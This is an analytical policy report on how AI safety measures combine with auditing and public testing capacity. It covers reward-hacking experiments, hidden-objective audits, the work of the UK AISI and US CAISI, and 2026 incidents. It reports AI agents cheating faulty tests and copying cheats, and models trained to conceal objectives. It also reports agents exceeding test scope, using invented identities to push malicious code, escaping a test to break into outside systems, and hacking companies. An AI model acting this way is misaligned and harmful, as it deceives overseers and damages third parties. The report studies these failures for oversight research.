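*Institutional AI* (2026) has the same gap because it does not test a written constitution and enforcement together. It places profit-seeking AI agents in a simulated market and compares three arrangements: no rules, a constitution that forbids collusion, and enforcement through monitoring and penalties.

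### Rejected work that other agents can see

A guard that blocks an action may still leave a trace that other agents can copy. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave 20,111 AI agents programming problems that each contained a faulty test. An agent could pass the test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. It could instead submit honest work that failed the test, or report the fault.

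Every agent in Vaid's experiments had the written rule, so the experiments test safety measures alone and together with governance capacity. They can show what a check adds to a rule, but the interaction between the two also depends on what the check would do without the rule.

A flawed check led to more cheating than no check. Agents who had the rule, and no earlier work to look at, cheated in 4 of 68 cases (6%). Among agents who also learned that the system would accept any work that passed the tests, the figure was 30 of 68 (44%). The groups also differed in another way, since the agents in the first belonged to teams and those in the second worked alone. When agents could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of them cheated.

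Vaid also tested an accurate check, in which an AI reviewer read the submitted code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats, nearly all labelled "rejected", cheated as well. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid thinks agents probably kept copying because even a rejected cheat shows them how to pass the test. Removing rejected work from the shared record might stop the copying, but nobody has tested that yet.

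These figures are for attempted cheats, and the same reviewer would presumably have rejected most of the new ones too. Copying becomes more serious when reviewers can't read everything, because a reviewer with time for half the submissions would let about 30 of the 59 new cheats through unread. In the earlier model, inspectors caught what safeguards missed, and each incident was separate. If incidents spread by example, inspectors need to catch failures and also control who sees them.

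Vaid's comparison of models hints at substitution. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and with an accepted cheat in view it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 cheated in 9% of cases when the record contained no accepted cheat and in 86% when it did. Keeping accepted cheats out of the record therefore lowered GPT-4.1's cheating rate by 77 percentage points and made no difference to Claude's. If the difference between the models comes from safety training, better training is a substitute for a better check.

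That assumption is doubtful, because the two models differ in much more than safety training. Vaid also tested only one Anthropic model, and cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

### What auditors need

Auditors have to find problems that nobody has described to them. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors can do this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to find it.

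*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the model's objective. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), a team with the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data found the objective, while the team that could only send the model requests through its ordinary interface did not.

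Tools and access are likely to depend on each other, because software for examining the inside of a model requires the model's weights, and no one can interpret billions of weights without software. The exercise supports only the first point, that tools require access, because its reported results compare levels of access, not teams with and without tools.

Four teams is also a very small sample. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a 25% chance that it would be the team with the least access. The exercise did not vary any safety measures, so all four teams belong in the "capacity only" situation.

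Goyal and colleagues studied the ingredients of an audit more systematically. They trained thousands of small detectors with different amounts of model access, data from the model and computing power, and measured how well each detector performed. Like the exercise by Marks and colleagues, their experiments cover only governing capacity. They found that access and data can be complements or substitutes, depending on what the auditor is looking for.

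One of their tasks was to catch a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Detectors given only the model's final yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance, however much data they had. Detectors also given the model's internal activity improved with more data, up to about 100 queries per model. Data and access to internal activity were complements here, because extra data helped only detectors with that access.

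Another task was to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie. The score is the probability that the detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The reported averages imply roughly these scores:

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| **No view of internal layers** | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| **View of one internal layer** | 0.92 | 0.98 |

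More data raises the score by 0.17 without internal access and by 0.06 with it, an interaction of −0.11, so the two are partial substitutes. Part of the interaction comes from the upper limit on the score. More data closes 63% of the remaining gap to a perfect score without internal access and 75% with it, and by that measure the two would be complements.

Real auditors may not know what kind of lie to look for. When Goyal and colleagues tested their best-equipped detectors on new kinds of lies, the average score dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. For detectors with internal access, more training data usually made the drop slightly worse, perhaps because they had learned features specific to one kind of lie. The table therefore covers a much easier problem than the one auditors face.

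In a third task, estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people, access to the model's internals hardly mattered. The estimate compares average outputs for the two groups, so an auditor mostly needs more outputs. A law that gave every auditor a model's weights could therefore be indispensable for detecting tampering but wasteful for discrimination audits.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers often see only a model's outputs. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Paying for more researchers would not have let them query that model.

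### Good tools that auditors fail to use

Access and tools may still achieve little if the auditor can't use them well. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and trained them not to admit it. An AI investigator tried to identify each model's hidden behaviour 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

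The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using only ordinary conversation. Three additional ways of prompting the model didn't improve on this when the investigator had to apply them itself, but they raised success to between 52% and 58% when a second AI system wrote many varied prompts for it.

Tools for examining or altering a model's internal activity were less useful. They raised success from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost 4 points on the models trained most thoroughly not to confess. One of these tools, intended to make models more honest, cut overall success to 22% because the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

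According to Sheshadri and colleagues, good tools went to waste because the investigator often left them unused, followed false leads from noisy ones, or saw the right clue without guessing what it meant. In two thirds of the runs that offered one prompting technique, the investigator never tried it. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable model might do better. But a human inspectorate with full legal access and few specialists could waste its tools in the same ways.

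*AuditBench* also reports something close to an interaction between developers' choices and auditors' tools. The best tool raised success from 40% to 87%, a gain of 46 points, on the models that were easiest to audit, while no tool added more than about 2 points on the hardest. The interaction between a model's training and the auditor's tools is therefore at least 44 points.

If developers could train models in ways that keep them easy to audit, this safety measure would make inspectors far more effective. However, the training differences in *AuditBench* came from how the researchers planted and hid the behaviours, not from safety measures, and the best tool happened to suit the kind of text used to train the easy models. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted this narrowly may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves.

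### What 272 experts expect

Experiments like these provide little evidence about catastrophes, so researchers often turn to expert judgement. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method to consult 272 experts in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts gave anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and could revise their answers.

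The experts considered 24 risks over five years in two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments continue their current activities but add no new measures against AI risks. In this scenario, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, they put it above 10% for only five, including dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and extreme concentrations of power.

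Business as usual corresponds to no additional spending on either safety measures or governing capacity. The other scenario probably corresponds to additional spending on both, since the experts gave developers and governance bodies the main responsibility for acting. Because it doesn't separate the two, comparing the scenarios can't show how they combine.

An expert who puts a risk at 20% under business as usual and 8% with mitigations could hold different views about how safety measures and governing capacity interact. If the expert thinks each would remove 6 points alone, the interaction is zero. If each would remove 2 points alone, the interaction is +8 points, and if each would remove 10, it is −8. The expert would give the same two estimates in all three cases. Asking about two more scenarios, one with better safeguards under today's regulators and one with stronger regulators but today's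 safeguards, would at least show which of these the experts believe.

The fall from 18 risks to five is also a crude measure of what mitigation achieves, because it only counts whether a risk drops below 10%. Experts put the risk from competition between developers at 16.6% under business as usual and below 10% with mitigations, but a fall from 10.5% to 9.5% would count just as much. With mitigations, they still put all 24 risks above 5%. Saeri and colleagues call the 10% level a convenient reference point and warn that small changes to their definitions could move some risks across it.

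### Enforcement taken for granted

Gan's race model, described earlier, assumed that someone could enforce a common speed limit on developers. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), makes a similar assumption about safety research. It models one developer that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Initially, safety research gets 5% and the probability of a catastrophe is 75%, a figure again taken from the AI Futures Project's scenario.

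In Gan's model, a regulator can move computing power from customers to safety research, up to a limit on how much service customers lose. Raising the safety share to a constant 14.8% lowers the risk from 75% to 57.7%. Doing more of the research early lowers it to 51% for the same loss of service, because knowledge gained early protects against every later danger. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of all computing power in safety research and returns to 5% halfway to the most advanced systems. If the initial risk is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

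The paper's summary gives these results without mentioning enforcement, but the model depends on it. Gan assumes, in a single sentence in the body of the paper, that the regulator can see how the developer uses its computing power and can enforce the split, and that the developer has no aims of its own. Governing capacity in the model is therefore perfect and costs nothing.

The 75% figure is the result with neither safety measures nor inspectors, and the 51% figure is the result with both. A developer without aims of its own would follow the schedule whether or not anyone was checking, so safety measures alone would also give 51%. The interaction between safety measures and inspectors is therefore zero by assumption.

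A small change shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer without inspectors promises to devote a constant 14.8% to safety research but delivers only 10%, leaving the rest with customers. Gan's equations then put the risk at about 65%:

| | No inspectors | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| **No promise (5% on safety)** | 75% | 75% |
| **Promise of 14.8% on safety** | 65% | 58% |

Inspectors remove 7 points of risk when there is a promise to check and have no effect otherwise. The interaction is therefore +7 points, all of it from the invented shortfall. A calibrated model could likewise produce almost any positive interaction, depending on the assumptions made about unsupervised developers.

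The paper suggests that perfect enforcement is a long way off. Gan cites Anthropic's registration statement, where the company describes its computing power as a single pool that it doesn't plan by individual workload. Anthropic's estimate that safety got about 6% of research computing power relies on rough labels for one week. Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as safety research, since some of it makes AI models more capable. Building accounts of computing use and hiring people to check them would be spending on governing capacity, which the paper's model leaves out.

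### Simulated packages of policies

Policymakers usually choose several measures at once, so a simulation that scores whole packages seems well suited to finding interactions between them. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) built one for three harms that generative AI may cause in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested the policies, such as having publishers disclose their use of AI or teaching digital literacy in schools.

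The simulation searches for packages with the highest value of

F = αM − βC + γD

where M is the reduction in harm, C is cost, D is public support, and α, β and γ are weights that the user chooses. Whether F can register an interaction between two policies depends on how each part is calculated.

The cost score, C, is the sum of the policies' separate costs, so it allows no interaction between them. Two policies that could share inspectors get the same cost score as if each needed its own.

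D is the average of the policies' separate ratings, so it can't show that people like two policies better together. Averaging also means that adding a popular policy to a slightly more popular one lowers the score. For example, disclosure by publishers is rated 19.7 and digital literacy teaching is rated 18.0, so the pair gets 18.9. If having no policy counts as zero, the interaction formula gives 18.9 − 19.7 − 18.0 = −18.8. This looks like strong substitution, but it results only from the averaging.

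M does allow for interactions between policies, because it depends on the whole package of chosen policies. A language model rewrites short stories about a harm as if all of those policies were in force. A language model that Barnett and colleagues had tuned to agree with public ratings then rates how severe and widespread the harm is in the original and rewritten stories. If two policies reinforced each other in the rewritten story, the score could reflect that effect.

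Barnett and colleagues don't report interactions between policies, but their averages suggest that extra policies add little. When the simulation chose policies for harm reduction alone, it selected about 11, and severity fell by 1.76 points on a five-point scale. When it chose for harm reduction and cost, it selected about three, and severity fell by 1.67 points. When harm, cost and public support had equal weight, it usually selected one, and severity fell by 1.28 points. Policies that substitute for one another would produce this pattern, but so would a rating scale with little room left at the bottom. The packages also contain different policies, so the figures don't show the effect of adding a policy to an existing package.

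The simulation doesn't sort policies into safety measures and governing capacity either, so none of its reported results corresponds to one of the four situations. Fact-checking by publishers would be a safety measure. Legal action against news organisations that spread fake news would need governing capacity, but the researchers judged it unworkable and excluded it whenever they took cost into account.

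The scores measure perceived harm, and people disagree widely about it. In the researchers' earlier data, agreement between individual raters was only 0.07, where 1 would be perfect. The language model tracked average ratings in newer data fairly well, however. Two policies can also work together in a story simply because that improves the plot.

Even so, the simulation may already provide the data for a factorial experiment. Barnett and colleagues first scored 1,000 random packages for each harm to set their scales. For most pairs of policies, that should include enough packages with both policies, only one, or neither to fit a regression with a product term.

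## Public testing bodies in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States both employ government scientists to test advanced AI models, often before release. Their experience shows the steps necessary to get from a test to a safer product, which the experiments and simulations leave out. Britain announced its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. The American body began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most of the events described here happened while it was CAISI.

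### Budgets and staff

The usual comparison, which Mint also makes, is about £66 million a year for AISI against $10 million for CAISI. Other reports give totals that seem to conflict, mostly because they cover different years or include different money. Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2025), published AISI's planned budget, and Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe the spending package that covered CAISI. With these, most of the figures fall into place:

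| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| £66 million | AISI's planned budget for 2025/26 |
| £240 million | AISI's planned budget for the four years from 2026/27, at £60 million a year |
| £360 million | Probably all government money for AISI from 2023 to 2030 |
| $10 million | CAISI's money from Congress for fiscal 2026 |
| $15 million | The same $10 million plus half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years |

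The £360 million figure comes from a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express. DSIT's plan accounts for £306 million of it, so the figure makes sense if AISI received about £54 million before April 2025. The $15 million figure comes from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. An Associated Press story in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, puts it at eight times. Both ratios are right, since at about $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is nearly six times $15 million and £60 million is eight times $10 million.

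The American figure probably understates public spending on AI testing. According to Lau and colleagues, the same package set aside at least $55 million for AI measurement research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI. Some of that research may help people test models, even though CAISI doesn't control the money.

AISI and CAISI differ less in staff than in funding. AISI has roughly 100 employees, more than three times as many as CAISI, according to Transformer. AISI staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year. If all 100 earned that much, their pay would total £14.5 million, about a quarter of the yearly budget, so most of AISI's money must go on other things.

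Recruiting is hard for both bodies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that model testers could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. But Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models.

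### From a test to a safer model

Neither body can order a developer to do anything, so a test makes a model safer only if the developer cooperates. The work has five steps, and each depends on both sides:

| Step | What the developer has to provide | What the tester has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Early models and safeguards, including versions with some protections switched off | Secure systems and people the developer trusts |
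| Finding | Documentation and data on how the safeguards respond | Expertise in AI and in the danger concerned, and enough time |
| Report | A contact who can get engineers to act | A detailed account that others can reproduce |
| Fix | Engineers, and a willingness to change the product | Advice on whether the flaw is part of a wider problem |
| Retest | Access to the changed system | Staff who are free to start again |

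OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased safeguards, models with some restrictions removed, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users' requests. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that AISI could keep testing.

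Over about the next three months, AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its policies, or retrained the filters, and AISI then tested again. The two teams met about once a week. By the end, AISI considered the full set of safeguards substantially stronger, and anyone trying to find a general way round them would have set off many warnings first.

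In July 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The flaws could have let a skilled attacker take control of a user's session. At first CAISI's staff thought nobody could exploit them, but after more work they found an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. An inspector with less time or expertise might have stopped at the first conclusion.

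Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that one flaw found by government testers led it to redesign the structure of its misuse filters rather than just patch the flaw, which belonged to a whole class of weaknesses.

These accounts are good evidence that testing can lead to fixes, but weaker evidence of how much those fixes reduce risk. The developers wrote them and have reason to present the partnerships as a success. Neither account gives attack success rates before and after the fixes. OpenAI also notes that AISI's special access exposed some failures that malicious users would have had much more trouble finding. Fixing those may prevent little harm today, but would matter more if attackers improved.

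One round of fixes also does not last. In 2026, AISI's testers got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking advice in about six hours, according to The Indian Express. AISI says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

Because each step depends on the one before, their success rates multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a public body gets early access to 80% of important models and finds half of the serious flaws in them, and that developers properly fix half of the flaws it reports. Public testing then removes 20% of all serious flaws. The table shows what happens if more testers raise the share they find to 75%, or if developers hire more safety engineers and raise the share they fix to 75%:

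| | Usual number of engineers | More engineers |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual number of testers** | 20% | 30% |
| **More testers** | 30% | 45% |

The interaction is +5 percentage points, so the testers and the engineers are complements. If access fell to 40% of models, every figure in the table and the interaction would halve.

However, a developer with more safety engineers will also find more flaws without outside help. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards, about what three people do in a year. In the example, extra testers remove another 10% of flaws when there are few engineers and 15% when there are many. If the larger team of engineers would have caught more than a third of that 15% anyway, engineers and testers become substitutes. Whether they are complements therefore depends on how many flaws only the public body would find, and neither company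 has published that number.

### A finding without a retest

In summer 2026, AISI was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks and found them taking unauthorised actions. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm outside the test.

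AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use, but it does show that testing can itself cause an incident. Spending on governing capacity therefore adds a little risk as well as removing some, unless part of the money goes on containing the tests. OpenAI's models also went beyond the scope of an AISI test that began on 25 July. AISI told OpenAI about this on 3 August, and OpenAI has called for better monitoring of such tests and clearer rules for stopping them and reporting problems.

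Anthropic accepted that failures in both its security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed. It paused some outside cyber tests and tightened containment and monitoring. In Anthropic's simulations, the next model, Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The company cautioned that the simulations don't predict how a model will behave in the real world.

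A retest by AISI before release would have been the natural way to check that improvement, but Anthropic didn't give AISI the model. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. Later in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined a second time and that OpenAI might do the same.

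Anthropic did not explain the first refusal when IT Pro asked. British officials suspected a wider protectionist shift among American companies, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to selected American organisations. But Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 in a similar way and still let AISI test it. Whatever the reason, AISI had the money and skill to test the model but no legal right to access it.

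### The June decisions in Washington

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that made Anthropic remove public access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) recount in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The government's testers didn't have the authority to force a withdrawal. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, the trigger for the controls was an alleged way round Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and the government acted within days of the launch.

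CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, seems to have tested the model a few days earlier. Its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer nevertheless describes the decision as the result of a struggle among people with access to the president, including former AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. CAISI's evaluations appear to have had little influence.

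This means that a better evaluation would probably have changed little. The decision may still have been right. CAISI's results may have supported it, but outsiders can't check because the government hasn't published them.

The controls removed both models at once, which no voluntary agreement with CAISI could have done. But members of both parties in Congress questioned their legal basis, a legal technology company sued, and the Commerce Department lifted them at the end of the month. A developer who wanted to avoid another order would have had trouble knowing which safeguard to improve. The authority would have done more for safety measures if it had come with a published standard and a test that a model could pass.

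An executive order that Trump had signed on 2 June took a gentler approach. It invites developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release, and rules out any compulsory licence, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). The order assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to design the tests, which are classified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that by September the government still hadn't published the framework it had completed in August.

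About a week after the order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put the order into effect, though it could continue testing inside the government. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, describes the halt as part of a contest between security officials and others over who should evaluate models. Developers including OpenAI argued for preserving CAISI's role.

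Publication matters most for a body without legal powers. A public report lets customers, journalists and legislators put pressure on a developer even when the testers can't. Unpublished findings from CAISI can affect a model only if the developer or a more powerful official acts on them.

CAISI had also lost two directors. In April the White House removed the first, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and the next resigned within months. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from CAISI to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics quoted in the Associated Press story fear that politics could alter or mute the findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring more attention and money. Either could be right, because the move would bring the testers closer to people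 with authority but make them less independent of those people.

CAISI's judgements of particular models were no longer public, but it continued some other public work. On 16 October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued voluntary advice on handling incidents in which AI agents break out of their limits during training or testing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists ten practices, such as restricting agents' network access and having outside experts check the controls. Scale AI, a data company, released a test of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with CAISI.

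AISI has better connections than CAISI. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In July 2026 a minister announced that AISI would move into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. These lists may understate CAISI's work, since some of its findings could be secret.

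### A regulator with legal powers

The EU's AI Office has legal powers that the British and American bodies lack. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model itself, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

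The European Commission says its AI Office has more than 125 staff, more than AISI. But they include lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and the office has many duties besides testing advanced models. Its budget is hard to compare with AISI's because it is part of the Commission.

The AI Office can demand access to models sold in Europe, but it could not have used that power in AISI's position in September, because Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations. Legal authority would also not have given the office AISI's experience of finding flaws. The office's powers to fine are only a few months old, so it is too early to say how well it will use them.

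### Money after the summer's incidents

An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and into other outside systems, after escaping from a test for which the company had deliberately left some safeguards off. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cyber tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes both cases and the bills that followed, including one that would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems.

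Both incidents happened during safety tests, so developers could have prevented them with better containment. Both governments nevertheless discussed spending more on governing capacity.

Britain went further, announcing an extra £120 million for AISI on 24 October. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* placed the announcement in the context of the summer's incidents. The Budget confirmed the sum four days later. It also included £40 million for a new unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

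HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for the money, so the size of the yearly increase is unclear. The money would raise AISI's yearly budget from £60 million to £100 million if spread over the three financial years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, or double it if spread over two years. The earlier plan was to cut the budget by 9% and keep AISI's work at its existing level.

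In the United States, a bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI would need. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a procedural rule that kept the committee from going above $20 million.

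The House Science Committee approved the bill in June, before the Hugging Face break-in, but the incident strengthened the case for more money. At a hearing the day after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Obernolte cited the break-in as proof of how urgent CAISI's work was, and Kratsios agreed that CAISI could use more resources.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September neither this bill nor the others in its package had reached the House floor, although Obernolte hoped for a combined vote in December. Democrats have since won control of both chambers, starting in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting a related bill on audits and incident reports, possibly without Obernolte, who wrote it with her. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets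 will have to start again.

More money for CAISI also wouldn't settle who has authority. A bipartisan bill from November would require developers to submit powerful models to the NSA for review before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. If Congress passed both bills, CAISI would have more testers, but the NSA would have the power to act on tests. This arrangement would work well only if the two shared their results.

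The incidents led to more funding in Britain, in line with the warning-sign argument, but in the United States they had so far led mainly to proposals. Other events may also have contributed to Britain's increase. Two days before it was announced, governments and companies had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

### What developers spend

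These sums are hard to compare with what developers themselves spend on safety, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to publish a yearly figure. The closest is a rough one-week estimate of about 6% of research computing power, which Gan cites from Anthropic's registration statement and which excludes salaries.

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is more than three times AISI's planned annual budget, though the credits probably cost the companies less than their face value. The credits will help the lab detect biological threats rather than make the companies' models safer.

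Mike Dixon, a Liberal Democrat peer, told Parliament that the leading global companies were spending about £500 billion this year. Most of that surely has nothing to do with safety, but if only 0.1% went to safety, that would be £500 million, about eight times AISI's yearly budget.

Without figures, nobody can say whether a public testing body is too small for the safety work it has to check. Another £10 million for AISI could be very productive if developers have many engineers ready to fix flaws but too few outside testers to find them. If the engineers already have more reports than they can handle, the extra money would mostly add to their backlog.

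### Separating money from everything else

AISI has more money, more staff and more political support than CAISI, and any of these could explain why its findings are more visible. Formal authority over developers can't explain the difference, because neither body has any. The EU's AI Office does have legal authority, but it also belongs to a different government, has a different mix of staff and does a much wider job. Separating the effects of money, authority, talent and political support would take 16 groups, one for each combination, as it would for the four parts of Gujarat's audit reform. There are only three bodies to compare.

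Changes within each body over time are more informative. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was taking no more than a day to fix the problems CAISI found, but a year later CAISI couldn't publish an assessment. A cut in funding can't explain this change, because Congress gave CAISI $10 million in each of three fiscal years and the loan added more in the third. AISI's budget was still several times CAISI's when Anthropic declined to give AISI Mythos 5.1, so a large budget doesn't guarantee access.

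Even these comparisons leave several explanations possible. Between 2025 and 2026 the models became much better at cyberattacks, which gave officials a reason for secrecy and companies a reason to limit access. CAISI also changed directors repeatedly. Any of these changes could have reduced CAISI's influence, with or without the executive order.

Comparing the two countries' safety records wouldn't help either, since a flaw that OpenAI fixes because of AISI is fixed for American users too.

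Two models released at about the same time allow a closer comparison. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September but did not test Mythos 5.1. If Mythos 5.1 later failed more often, the lack of an AISI test would be only one possible reason. The two companies build and protect their models differently, Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for a small group of approved users, and Anthropic itself decided which model to withhold from AISI.
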